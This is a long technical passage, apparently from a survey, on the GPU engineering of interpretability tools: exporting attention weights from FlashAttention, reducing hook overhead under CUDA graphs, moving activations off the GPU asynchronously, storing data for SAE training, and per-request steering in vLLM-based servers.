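Storing the attention scores and weights in GPU memory would also be slow. The GPU would write the scores, read them for the softmax, write the weights and read them back to combine the values. At the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, these transfers would take 0.64 milliseconds per head, while the arithmetic would take about 0.14 milliseconds at the GPU's nominal speed.

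FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the same output without storing the matrix. It loads the keys and values in blocks small enough for the fast memory inside the processor. The difficulty is that a softmax weight depends on all the scores in its row, and the kernel has only processed some of them. FlashAttention therefore keeps three running results for each query: the largest score so far, m; the sum of the exponentials, ℓ; and the weighted sum of the values, O. For each new block it computes

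m_new = max(m, largest score in the block)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m_new)

O_new = e^(m − m_new) × O + Σ e^(s − m_new) × v

where s is the score of a key in the block and v its value vector. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials small, since e^90 is already too large for an ordinary 32-bit number. When a larger maximum turns up, the factor e^(m − m_new) rescales the earlier sums to match. After the last block, the kernel divides O by ℓ.

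Suppose a query has scores of 1 and 2 in the first block and 4 and 0 in the second. After the first block, the running maximum m is 2 and the running sum of exponentials ℓ is e^−1 + 1 = 1.37. In the second block, m rises to 4, so the old sum is multiplied by e^−2, which reduces it to 0.19, and the new keys bring ℓ to 1.20.

| Key | Score | Weight when the kernel processes its block | Final weight |
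|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

FlashAttention never computes the final weights in the last column. By the time ℓ has its final value, the kernel has already added the first block's contribution to O and discarded its scores. A PyTorch hook can read the attention module's input and output, but neither contains the weights.

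### Exporting only the large weights

FlashInspect, a modified FlashAttention kernel by Blum and colleagues, is designed for the many methods that use only the large attention weights. The researcher sets a threshold τ. As the kernel processes each block, it saves the position and score of every key whose weight so far is at least τ.

This cannot miss a key that belongs in the final list, because further keys can only add to the sum of exponentials, so each weight can only fall. Some saved keys' weights will fall below τ, and a second small kernel removes those keys once the final m and ℓ are available. In the example with τ = 0.2, the first kernel saves keys 1, 2 and 3, and the second removes keys 1 and 2.

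The final list is short because the weights for each query sum to 1, so no more than 1/τ weights can reach the threshold τ. A threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 keys per query, or 1.6 million entries per head for 16,384 tokens, compared with 268 million in the full matrix. Blum and colleagues allow the temporary list 16 times the final limit, which at this threshold is about a tenth as many entries as the full matrix, and each entry also stores its position. If the space runs out, the kernel marks the output as incomplete, but this never happened in their experiments.

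On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts of 16,000 tokens and answers of 2,000, FlashInspect increased the average time between tokens by 4.9% and reduced throughput by 5.2%. Computing the scores a second time outside FlashAttention increased the time between tokens by 22.7% and reduced throughput by 19.9%. The paper does not state the threshold, which matters because a lower one makes the kernel write more.

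A threshold also leaves out some heads entirely. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each token gets a weight of 0.001, so with τ = 0.01 the head's list is empty. FlashInspect also only reads the weights, so an experiment that replaces a head's attention pattern needs a different kernel.

Many experiments don't need a special kernel, because the full attention matrix is small for a short prompt. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) switched to ordinary attention to record every attention weight in Qwen3-0.6B for a 17-token John and Mary prompt, which has only 289 pairs of positions. At 100 tokens, a matrix still takes only 20 kilobytes per head.

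For a long prompt, the researcher may need only the attention row for the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Recomputing that row takes one query and all the keys, about 4 million operations per head, and the rows for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B take up 34 MB. The hook has to capture the queries and keys as the attention kernel receives them. Llama models first rotate both by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a hook on the layer that computes them captures the wrong values, from before the rotation.

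### Lost compilation and waiting for copies

A hook that reads activations during generation can slow the model by forcing it back to eager execution or by making the GPU wait while data moves to the CPU. Yu and colleagues separated these two effects in tests of DMI-Lib, their library for recording activations.

DMI-Lib adds a custom operation to the model at each point of interest. This operation launches a kernel that copies the activation to a reserved part of GPU memory, and the model continues without waiting. A separate CPU thread collects the data later. Because the operation uses no Python during the run, it can be part of a CUDA graph.

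The test ran Qwen3-1.7B on 64 prompts of 128 tokens, with and without recording, and timed a prefill and the last of ten decode steps.

| Method | Added to prefill | Added to decode |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hooks | 114% | 117% |
| Hugging Face's built-in output of hidden states | 106% | 11% |
| DMI-Lib without GPU staging | 22% | 64% |
| DMI-Lib | 1.4% | 5.1% |

Without the staging area on the GPU, DMI-Lib calls Python at each hook point, so the model can no longer replay a CUDA graph. Compute accounted for 98% of the added time in prefill and 95% in decode. Losing compilation therefore slowed prefill by about 21% and decode by about 60% on its own. Decode slows more because kernel launches take up a larger share of each step.

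The Hugging Face library's built-in output shows the other source of delay. It barely disturbs the computation, but the model can't continue until the data has moved. In this test, prefill processed 8,192 tokens and each decode step processed 64. The residual stream at all 28 layers takes about 0.9 GB for prefill and 7 MB for a decode step, which explains why waiting for the transfer doubled prefill time but hardly affected decode time.

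PyTorch hooks have both problems. In prefill, their 114% slowdown is close to the slowdown from waiting alone. In decode, the two problems together would add only about 72%, but the measured slowdown is 117%. I suspect the rest comes from stopping at every layer. Each `.cpu()` call empties the queue of kernels, and in decode the CPU isn't running ahead of the GPU, so it can't make up the lost time.

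These percentages apply to a model that was already optimised. Hooks would cause a smaller percentage slowdown in plain PyTorch, which already runs without compilation. The slowdown is also smaller for larger models. With seven hooks in every layer of models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, PyTorch hooks added 34 to 60% to the total time of a batch job on an H100, while DMI-Lib added 0.4 to 6.8%.

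Yu and colleagues tested only hooks that read activations. A patch or a steering vector doesn't require a copy to the CPU, so an experiment that only changes activations should avoid that wait and lose only the speedup from compilation.

### Making hooks cheaper

Hooks that stay on the GPU hardly slow down a packed sweep, so there may be nothing to fix. One pass of the GPT-2 XL sweep with 250 rows keeps the GPU busy for about 190 milliseconds, while the CPU needs only 20 milliseconds to launch the kernels. The remedies below are mainly for generation and small batches, starting with those that take the least work.

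Researchers can reduce the slowdown by attaching hooks only to the layers under study, removing old hooks, and keeping saved activations on the GPU until the pass finishes. In a test by Yu and colleagues, PyTorch hooks added 28% to the running time with the smallest set of hooks and 300% with the largest. But using fewer hooks does not let the model run as a compiled program again. When Blum and colleagues used nnsight to steer a single layer, each token still took about two and a half times as long as in plain vLLM.

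**Replace Python branches with tensor operations.** Suppose that a hook should steer the model only when a probe's score exceeds a threshold. The natural code makes the CPU wait for the score:

```
if (h[0, -1] @ probe).item() > threshold:
    h = h + 4.0 * v
```

The same rule can run as arithmetic on the GPU:

```
on = (h[:, -1] @ probe > threshold).to(h.dtype)
h = h + on[:, None, None] * strength * v
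saved.copy_(h)
```

Here `on` is 1 for the rows that should be steered and 0 for the others. The GPU does the addition either way, which wastes a little work but keeps the sequence of kernels fixed. This version can also steer some rows and not others, while the first version handles only one prompt. PyTorch's developers made a similar change to the function that limits the size of gradients in training. According to NVIDIA, an early version tested on the CPU whether the gradients were too large, and later versions always multiply them by a factor of at most 1.

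The strength is now a tensor on the GPU, so the researcher can change it between replays with `strength.copy_(...)`. Writing `strength = new_tensor` would create a tensor at another address, and the replay would keep reading the old one. The researcher should register the `saved` tensor as a model buffer. If it is an ordinary input, PyTorch may skip the CUDA graph for that function and only log a message.

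This approach becomes wasteful when the optional step is large, such as running a sparse autoencoder. Recording the layers before and after the decision as separate CUDA graphs may then be better, even though it adds one wait per pass.

Some hooks need code that `torch.compile` cannot trace. Exempting the hook from compilation with `torch._dynamo.disable` is a quick solution, but it causes a graph break. In the PyTorch forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a user did this to run C code inside hooks. Someone replied that this was reasonable but suggested a custom operator for anyone willing to do more work.

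A custom operator is a function that a developer registers with PyTorch. The compiler keeps the call in its graph and does not change the operator's contents. If the operator only launches GPU kernels, a CUDA graph can record them. DMI-Lib works this way. Once the operator exists, each new recording point takes two lines of model code and can go anywhere PyTorch code can reach, including inside a module. The GPU still has to write the activation to memory at that point, so the operator can prevent a fusion. An operator that uses the CPU needs a tag marking it as unsafe for CUDA graphs, because PyTorch treats operators as safe by default.

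**Build the hook points into the compiled model.** For a sweep, the researcher can add one line to each layer before compiling:

`h = h + mask[layer] * (patch[layer] - h)`

This is the mask from the packed sweep, with an entry for each layer. Both tensors keep their addresses, so the next patch only requires copying new numbers into them, and one recording works for the whole sweep. In Llama-3.1-8B, patch vectors for all 32 layers take 17 MB for a decode step with 64 rows, which an H100 reads in about 5 microseconds. A prefill of 16,384 tokens would need 4.3 GB, so in that case it makes sense to include only the layers that the sweep will patch.

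This takes the most programming, and the model has to compile before the first run. Blum and colleagues built a more general version into vLLM, which takes 28 seconds to restart with Llama-3.1-8B, mostly to record CUDA graphs. If the compiled model saves 10 milliseconds per decode step, it recovers those 28 seconds after 2,800 steps, or about six answers of 500 tokens.

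## Getting activations off the GPU without stalling it

Researchers who want to keep activations have to move them from the GPU to the CPU's memory, and often on to disk. They can check in advance whether the hardware can keep up. For the residual stream,

bytes per token = layers × width × bytes per number

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so saving the residual stream at every layer in bf16 takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 262 kB, per token. Processing each token takes about 16 billion operations, so an H100 running at 40% of its peak can prefill about 25,000 tokens per second, which produces about 6.6 GB of residual streams per second.

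The data leaves the GPU over a PCIe link. NVIDIA lists the H100's link at 128 GB per second counting both directions, so copies to the CPU can use at most 64 GB per second.

| Saved from Llama-3.1-8B during prefill | Per token | Per second |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 8 kB | 0.2 GB |
| Logits | 257 kB | 6.4 GB |
| Residual stream, all layers | 262 kB | 6.6 GB |
| Hidden values of the MLPs, all layers | 918 kB | 23 GB |
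| All attention weights, 2,048-token prompts | 4.2 MB | 105 GB |

Only the attention weights exceed the link's capacity, but a disk is slower. One that writes 5 GB per second falls behind even when the researcher saves just the residual stream at every layer, and a billion tokens of these activations would fill 262 TB.

Small models produce more data for the same amount of arithmetic, because the data grows with the width of the model and the arithmetic with its square. At 40% of peak, GPT-2 Small would process 1.6 million tokens and produce 29 GB of residual streams per second. Some machines have a faster link between the CPU and GPU, such as NVIDIA's 900 GB per second connection between its Grace CPU and a Hopper GPU. That is seven times the speed of PCIe and would be enough for the attention weights, but it wouldn't speed up writing to disk.

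### Copies that stop the model

A `.cpu()` call in a hook can stall the GPU even when the link to the CPU is nearly empty, because it makes the CPU wait for the queue of kernels to empty. PyTorch's *Host-to-device syncs are bad too* (2026) explains that most of this wait is harmless, because the GPU is busy with the queue. The GPU loses time afterwards, when it has to wait for each kernel launch until the CPU gets ahead again. This idle time is easy to miss because a profiler shows it as small gaps scattered over the rest of the step. If the activation is large, the GPU also sits idle while the data crosses the link.

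An asynchronous copy lets the CPU continue immediately. It needs pinned memory, which is CPU memory that the operating system may not move, so the GPU can write to it directly. For a single hook, the code is short:

```
buffer = torch.empty(shape, dtype=torch.bfloat16, pin_memory=True)
done = torch.cuda.Event()

def hook(module, inputs, h):
    buffer.copy_(h, non_blocking=True)
    done.record()

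# after the forward pass
done.synchronize()
save(buffer)
```

The event marks the point in the GPU's queue where the copy ends. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Non-blocking device to host transfer* warns that the CPU must wait for the copy to finish before using the result. Otherwise, the program may save old or incomplete numbers, and PyTorch raises no error.

This code frees the CPU, but the GPU still runs the copy in sequence with the model's kernels, so the next kernel waits for it. Putting the copy in a separate queue, called a stream, lets it overlap with computation. PyTorch would normally reuse the activation's memory soon after the next layer has read it, so that reuse must be delayed until the copy ends.

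A single line that makes the CPU wait for the GPU can cancel the benefit of an asynchronous copy. PyTorch describes a typical case in which someone replaces `loss.item()` with an asynchronous copy, but the step takes as long as before because another line, `local[:, SUM_COLS]`, still causes a wait. `SUM_COLS` is a Python tuple of column numbers, which PyTorch turns into a CPU tensor and copies to the GPU before waiting. A hook that selects neurons with a Python list causes the same wait on every pass. The researcher can avoid this by creating the index tensor on the GPU before the run, and can find most such lines with `torch.cuda.set_sync_debug_mode("error")`, which makes them raise an error.

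### Activations that stay on the GPU

Saving all the activations on the GPU until the run ends also avoids waiting, but it uses memory that the model needs for its batch. In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the residual stream of every layer adds 262 kB per token to the 130 kB of the KV cache. An H100 has about 64 GB left after loading the weights, which can hold the KV cache for 490,000 tokens, but only 160,000 if it also holds their residual streams. This cuts the largest possible batch to a third, which slows decode.

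The Hugging Face library's built-in option keeps the activations until the whole batch finishes. In tests by Yu and colleagues on an H100, it ran out of memory at a batch size of 64. DMI-Lib reserved a fixed 2 GB of GPU memory and emptied it continuously. With Qwen3-14B, 250-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, uncompiled Hugging Face code could run 180 sequences at once while saving activations with DMI-Lib, compared with 183 when saving nothing. Compiled code could run 116 with DMI-Lib, compared with 124 when saving nothing.

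### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

To collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire modified the inference server SGLang so that the model never waits for the CPU or the disk. Each activation goes through four steps:

1. The GPU copies the activation into a staging buffer in its own memory. Goodfire reserves this space in advance, so the program doesn't have to allocate memory during the run.
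2. The CPU adds a small record to a ring buffer, a queue of fixed size that reuses its slots. The record contains a reference to the staged copy, the origin of its tokens and a CUDA event that marks when the copy is complete.
3. A side thread on the CPU takes the record, waits for the event and copies the activation to pinned memory. Only this thread waits, while the model continues with the next layers.
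4. A writer thread compresses the activations, restores their order and saves them to disk.

SGLang mixes tokens from different texts in one batch and splits long texts into chunks, so the writer has to work out where each token belongs. If the chunks are 2,048 tokens long, token 10 of the third chunk is token 4,106 of the document, counting from zero. The writer separates the texts, adds each chunk's starting position to its token positions, and labels each piece so that later programs can join the pieces.

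Goodfire reports 14,000 tokens per second on a node with eight GPUs. For 3 billion tokens on ten nodes, that gives

3,000,000,000 / (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds

or just under six hours, as Goodfire says. It puts a naive approach on the same hardware at close to a week, which would be about 28 times slower. The storage figure is plausible too. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 numbers, so 3 billion vectors in bf16 take 43 TB, and Goodfire's 33 TB means that compression removed about a quarter.

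The PCIe link was never close to its limit. One node produced 14,000 tokens per second at 14,336 bytes each, or 0.2 GB per second, and a single link can carry 64 GB per second. The node took about 585 milliseconds to process a batch of 8,192 tokens, and the batch's 117 MB of activations could cross the link in about 2 milliseconds. Compressing and writing 117 MB can easily take a few hundred milliseconds, so moving that work to another thread probably helped more than the asynchronous copy did. Goodfire gives no timing for the same server without this pipeline, and much of the 28-fold difference may come simply from using an inference server.

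The harvest needed only prefill, even for text the model had written. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a finished answer produces the same activations when the model reads it as when the model wrote it, apart from rounding. Goodfire could generate the texts beforehand and then process all the tokens of each text in parallel. It also left out support for CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decode. Using only prefill doesn't work for a monitor that has to react while the model is writing. If the researcher steered the model during generation, the same steering must run during prefill.

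### Two rings in DMI-Lib

Goodfire's CPU code adds a record every time the model reaches the hook, but a CUDA graph would skip that code during replay. In DMI-Lib, the GPU writes the record, so it also works during compiled decode.

It uses two ring buffers. The payload ring, in GPU memory, holds the activations. The meta ring, in memory that the CPU and GPU can both access, holds a 64-byte record for each activation with its location, length and a ready flag. When the model reaches a hook point, a kernel copies the activation into the payload ring and then writes the record. A CPU thread keeps checking the meta ring and copies finished activations to pinned memory in batches. Another thread moves them to ordinary memory, because pinned memory is limited.

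The GPU's record doesn't include the request or the token positions. Before each pass, the CPU has information on which hook points will run and for which requests, so it prepares a list of labels in that order. DMI-Lib later matches the first activation with the first label, and so on.

Saving a value can slightly change the model's output, because the GPU has to write it to memory in bf16, while a fused kernel would have kept more digits. Yu and colleagues found this in Qwen3-0.6B when they saved queries and keys. Saving values at their other hook points left the output bit-for-bit identical.

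In the batch jobs with seven hooks per layer, nnsight added 62% to the running time on average, even more than PyTorch hooks, while DMI-Lib added less than 7%. When the jobs saved only the residual stream of each layer, the final normalisation and the logits, DMI-Lib added 1.9% and nnsight 39%. Rewriting Hugging Face's generation loop by hand added 29%, but this method can save only the values that Hugging Face already exposes.

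These jobs ran slowly enough to leave plenty of time to hide the copying. In a related test with Qwen3-4B, generating 500 tokens for each of ten batches took 384 seconds, or about 77 milliseconds per decode step, although an H100 can read that model's weights in 2.4 milliseconds. By the formula above, the data rate was about half a gigabyte per second, less than 1% of the link's capacity. DMI-Lib also kept its database in memory for the main comparison. Writing it to disk added another 4.9% in the Qwen3-4B test.

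vLLM is a harder test because it generates tokens much faster. Yu and colleagues sent requests at random intervals and saved the residual stream at every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, DMI-Lib raised the time per token from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. The overhead stayed below 10% for all three models up to 16 requests per second. Yu and colleagues tested rates up to 256 requests per second but report no such bound above 16.

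The vLLM-Hook plug-in, which waits for every copy to finish, took 152 to 252 milliseconds to produce the first token even at one request per second, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM. Each later token took 5 to 8 times as long as with plain vLLM. The debugging interface of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference software, took 9.3 milliseconds per token with Qwen3-4B, about twice as long as vLLM without any capture.

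### When the link is full

No buffer helps for long if the model produces data faster than the link can carry it. Suppose that the hooks produce P bytes per second, the link carries W and the buffer holds S. The buffer then fills after

S / (P − W) seconds

If the model produces 105 GB of attention weights per second, as in the table, and the link carries 50 GB per second in practice, a 2 GB buffer fills in 36 milliseconds and a 4 GB buffer in 72. Once the buffer is full, the model can run only as fast as the link empties it, and the job takes P/W times as long.

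Yu and colleagues tested this in a prefill job with 325 hooks, including the full attention weights. DMI-Lib added 575 to 726% to the running time, compared with 807% for PyTorch hooks, so its faster design made little difference once the link was full. Larger buffers only postponed the slowdown. With a small set of hooks, DMI-Lib added 13 to 32%.

The remedy is to capture less. Before a run, the researcher can turn off hook points, which removes their copy kernels from the model. For the rest, DMI-Lib offers two policies. Under complete capture, the default, the model waits whenever the buffer is full, so no data is lost. Under best-effort capture, the model keeps running and DMI-Lib drops the activations of some requests. It can drop the newest requests first, since the older ones will probably finish sooner, or keep only requests that match a rule, such as those whose prompts start with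 certain text. The CPU writes this selection to a list that the copy kernel reads at each step, so the selection can change without a new CUDA graph.

In the overload test, dropping requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%. That is still a noticeable slowdown, although Yu and colleagues describe it as not affecting inference.

Researchers can often shrink the data further by doing part of the analysis on the GPU. A probe reduces an 8,192-byte vector to a 4-byte score. If a steering vector is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text, the GPU can keep a running sum for each kind and send only the two sums. A trained SAE with 32 active features per token reduces the vector to the indices and values of those features, which take about 192 bytes. Encoding one layer with an SAE of 32,768 features adds less than 2% to the arithmetic of Llama-3.1-8B, but encoding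 all 32 layers adds about 50%.

Each of these steps discards information. If the researcher later wants to train a different probe, the model has to process the texts again, so it makes sense to keep complete activations for at least a small sample.

### Storing or recomputing for SAE training

An SAE can reduce the data only after it has been trained, and training one takes billions of complete vectors. Each training step is short, so the vectors also have to arrive quickly. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that a training step on a batch of 4,096 vectors takes 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips. At 14 kB per vector, one SAE needs 1.3 GB of data per second.

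The project stored its activations on disk, using about 100 TiB for eight billion tokens at one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and about 17 PiB for all places in two models. (A TiB is about 10% more than a TB, and a PiB is 1,024 TiB.) Several training jobs read from shared servers, so each disk read could serve all of them. Storing the activations let the researchers retrain an SAE with a different sparsity at any time, and the paper estimates that storing them for 10 to 100 days costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

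That estimate depends on hardware and prices, as the paper acknowledges, and can reverse. An H100 at 40% of its peak could process 8 billion tokens with Gemma 2 9B in about 100 hours. This would cost about $300 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, while storing 100 TiB at $20 per terabyte per month costs about $2,200 a month. At these prices, storage is worthwhile only if researchers would otherwise regenerate the data more than seven times a month. Gemma Scope used 32-bit numbers, and bf16 would halve the storage.

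*Llama Scope* (2024), a similar project for Llama-3.1-8B, recomputed the activations instead of saving them to disk. It estimates that text takes 2 bytes per token and one activation takes 8 kB, 4,096 times as much. (Llama 3.1 has too many different tokens for two-byte numbers, so about 2,000 times is more realistic.) The language model fills a buffer with activations, and the SAE trains on them in random order. Once the SAE has used half the buffer, the language model refills it and the program reshuffles the contents. Every new round of training needs the forward passes again, unless the researcher trains all the SAEs in parallel from the same buffer.

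The random order matters because neighbouring tokens have related activations, and an SAE could learn patterns that come only from the order. Shuffling is easy in a buffer but difficult on disk. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes a 100 TB dataset that took days to shuffle with the original method because every job had to read all of it. In the new method, each job reads one part, shuffles it and distributes it over 100 files. Combining the first file from every job gives the first hundredth of the final dataset, which still needs shuffling. If a machine can hold 100 GB in memory, two passes are enough for 10 TB and three for 1,000 TB.

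Storing fewer activations may avoid much of this work. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on the same total number of vectors but varied how many were distinct. One SAE might train on 1.28 billion distinct vectors once each, while another trained on 20 million vectors 64 times each. They measured quality by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and looked for the smallest dataset that scored within 0.005 of the best result.

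| Dictionary size, 1.28 billion training vectors | Different vectors needed | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features | 20 million | 0.15 TiB |
| 32,000 features | 40 million | 0.30 TiB |
| 64,000 features | 80 million | 0.60 TiB |
| 128,000 features | 160 million | 1.19 TiB |

Storing all 1.28 billion vectors from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B would take 9.54 TiB, so repetition reduces storage by a factor of 8 to 64. It also saves forward passes. If C_gen is the compute needed to generate one vector and C_SAE the compute needed to train on it, using U different vectors for N training examples reduces the total by a factor of

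N × (C_gen + C_SAE) / (U × C_gen + N × C_SAE)

The tests used layer 15, so generating a vector takes about half a forward pass, or 7 billion operations. Training an SAE with 32,000 features on that vector takes about 1.6 billion. For an SAE of that size, repetition reduces the compute by a factor of about 4.7, much less than the 32-fold saving in storage, because the SAE still has to train on all 1.28 billion examples. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

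Repetition can't teach the SAE a feature that never occurs in the stored data. If a feature occurs in a fraction p of tokens and the tokens are independent, the probability that it is absent from U tokens is (1 − p)^U. A feature that appears once in 10 million tokens has a 14% chance of being absent from a set of 20 million, and its absence would barely change explained variance. In a run with 640 million training vectors and 32,000 features, explained variance levelled off at 40 million different vectors, but automatic ratings of how interpretable the features are came close to their best value only at 160 million. The differences were small, and Koriagin and colleagues trained each SAE only once, so some of the differences may be noise. For research on rare features, a larger dataset or a regularly refilled buffer is safer.

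## Interventions in a server that handles many requests at once

Faster decode steps reduce the time needed to generate each answer, but the time for thousands of steered answers also depends on how the software batches them. Hugging Face's ordinary generation code takes a fixed batch of prompts and runs it until the longest answer is complete. If 31 answers in a batch of 32 end after 200 tokens and the last runs to 2,000, the GPU computes 64,000 tokens, of which only 8,200 belong to an answer.

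Inference servers avoid this waste through continuous batching, which re-forms the batch at every forward pass. When one answer ends, a waiting request takes its place in the next pass. vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM all use this method, according to *Blink* (2026), a paper on serving models without the CPU.

The server must process a new request's whole prompt, while requests already in progress need only one token each per pass. At the 25,000 tokens per second estimated earlier for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, a 20,000-token prompt would hold up every other answer for 0.8 seconds. With chunked prefill, the server processes the long prompt in pieces of, say, 2,048 tokens and adds the other requests' decode tokens to each pass, so the other answers get a new token about every 80 milliseconds. *LAPS* (2026) describes a scheduler for prompts of mixed lengths that also processes long prompts in fixed-size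 chunks but keeps them separate from short ones.

### One flat tensor

In a server, each request contributes a different number of tokens to a pass, so the activation tensor cannot keep separate dimensions for rows and token positions. As Blum and colleagues explain, the server puts all the tokens one after another in a tensor of shape

[num_tokens, d_model]

and the attention kernel uses the boundaries between requests to keep them apart. Almost no padding remains. A server that uses CUDA graphs only has to round the total up to a recorded size. In an example from *CoRun* (2026), a pass with 31 tokens gets one masked padding token so that it can use the graph for 32.

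Hooks written for ordinary batches don't work correctly on the server's flat tensor, and sometimes they fail without raising an error. For example, `h[:, -1]` selects the last token of every prompt in an ordinary batch, but in the flat tensor it selects the last number of every token's vector.

Suppose that a pass contains three requests. Request A is prefilling a prompt of 5 tokens, B is decoding 1 token, and C is prefilling the last 3 tokens of its prompt. The researcher wants to steer only B. In pseudo-code:

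```
start  = [0, 5, 6, 9]     # A: rows 0-4, B: row 5, C: rows 6-8
length = [5, 1, 3]
steer  = [0, 1, 0]        # one entry per request

mask = repeat each steer[i] length[i] times
     = [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0]

h = h + mask[:, None] * strength * v
```

Request i occupies rows `start[i]` through `start[i+1] - 1`. The mask has one entry per token, and only row 5 receives the steering vector.

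By the next pass, A and C have finished their prompts, so A, B and C each decode one token. A new request, D, joins with a 4-token prompt. The offsets are now [0, 1, 2, 3, 7], and B's token is in row 1. A hook that still changed row 5 would steer the third token of D's prompt instead of B's token, without causing an error. The software therefore has to rebuild the mask before every pass.

Requests can also use different steering vectors. The software stores all the vectors in one table, with a vector of zeros as entry 0, and gives each row of the batch the index of its vector. A thousand vectors for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take only 8 MB.

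Changing one particular token of a prompt takes one more number, because an earlier pass may have processed part of the prompt already:

row = start of the request + position in the prompt − tokens already processed

If the chunks are 2,048 tokens long, token 2,500 falls in the second chunk. If the request starts at row 40 in the pass that processes this chunk, the token is in row 40 + 2,500 − 2,048 = 492. In the pass that processes the first chunk, the formula gives a row past the end of the request, so the code must check for this and change nothing in that pass.

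### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute built this bookkeeping into vLLM-Lens, a plug-in for vLLM. A researcher sends each prompt with steering vectors to apply or a list of layers whose activations should be saved. According to the *vLLM-Lens* package page, the plug-in attaches PyTorch hooks and reads the request IDs and start offsets (`query_start_loc`) that vLLM already records for every pass. The hooks apply each operation only to the rows of the request it was sent with.

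vLLM-Lens copies saved activations to the CPU's memory, compresses them without loss, and returns them with the answer. The server often computes a few tokens beyond the end of an answer, so the plug-in also cuts off the surplus activations.

Unlike Hugging Face, vLLM also passes the residual stream between layers as two tensors, one with the latest output and one with the sum of what came before, and custom hooks need to account for this. *VERS* (2026), which steers the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, therefore uses a hook that edits the sum of the two. Simple steering can add its vector to either tensor, because the next layer adds them together. But a hook that saves only the first tensor misses most of the stream. A patch that overwrites only the first tensor with a complete saved stream is also wrong, because the next layer still adds the second.

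The developers timed vLLM-Lens on 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions. OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, answered each prompt while the software saved one layer's residual stream for every token. On a single GPU, vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face with hooks, 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight 0.6.3, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving the residual stream.

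The developers give several caveats about these figures. They ran every tool on the cluster they had optimised their own tool for. A newer version of nnsight, still in development, matched vLLM-Lens in a provisional single-GPU test. For the libraries without continuous batching, they started at a batch size of 512 and halved it until the run fitted in memory, so the batch they used could be little more than half the largest that would fit. However, they expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in real audits, where each prompt may need a different operation.

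Most of the speedup over Hugging Face comes from vLLM itself. If vLLM-Lens is 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face and 20% slower than plain vLLM, then plain vLLM is about 10 times faster than Hugging Face. The 20% loss may be larger for small models. PyTorch hooks do not run during a CUDA graph replay, so vLLM-Lens presumably has to do without the graphs and launch each kernel individually. The launch time matters less in OPT-30B than in a small model, because an H100 already takes 18 milliseconds to read OPT-30B's 60 GB of weights.

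### How much comes from batching

In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) timed steering with one prompt at a time and with many at once. EasySteer wraps the layers of vLLM's models in code that changes their output, and can limit a steering vector to certain layers, positions, tokens or phases of generation. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an A6000 workstation GPU, using mathematics problems with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. They added a steering vector of zeros at all 28 layers, which takes as long as adding any other vector but leaves the answers unchanged.

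| Tokens per second | One prompt at a time | Many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| repeng | 35 | 317 |
| pyreft | 28 | 653 |
| EasySteer | 57 | 7,074 |
| vLLM without steering | 68 | 7,563 |

With many prompts, EasySteer was 22 times faster than repeng and 11 times faster than pyreft, two steering libraries based on Hugging Face. With one prompt, it was 1.6 and 2 times faster, respectively, so batching and memory management account for most of the gain. A researcher who tests a steering vector on one prompt at a time gains much less from a server.

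With many prompts, steering every layer reduced EasySteer's throughput by 6.5%, and applying three vectors in every layer reduced it by 9.4%. For answers of at most 128 tokens, the losses were 12% and 19%. Blum and colleagues found losses of 56 to 82% when they ran four steering methods in EasySteer's eager mode. Their baseline was vLLM with CUDA graphs, whereas the baseline of Xu and colleagues probably ran without CUDA graphs, judging by its 15 milliseconds per token, which is slow for such a small model.

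### ORIGAMI

Blum and colleagues designed ORIGAMI to put interventions inside vLLM's CUDA graphs while still letting each request choose its own. They call an intervention an app. Based on a survey of 20 published methods, they describe an app by four properties: whether it reads or writes an activation, what condition triggers it, which layers it acts in, and where in a layer it acts.

One of their examples makes a model refuse harmful requests. At layer 12, a kernel compares each token's activation with a vector representing the condition, and stores a yes or no in a small area of GPU memory. At layers 15 to 23, other kernels read this value and add a refusal vector where it is yes. The CPU isn't involved in the decision, so the GPU never has to wait for it.

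ORIGAMI compiles the apps into the model before the server starts, so their kernels are part of the recorded graph. A table in GPU memory holds one bit for each combination of request and app. Before every pass, the software fills this table to match the current batch, and each kernel checks its bits to find the rows it may change. For 64 requests and 10 apps, the table takes 80 bytes. The table's address never changes, so the same recording works for any mixture of requests.

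An app still launches its kernels when all its bits are zero. To avoid these launches, an operator can switch off the whole app, which disables its kernels in the recorded graph between two passes. This takes microseconds, while restarting vLLM without the app takes a minute for Qwen3-32B and loses the KV caches of all requests in progress.

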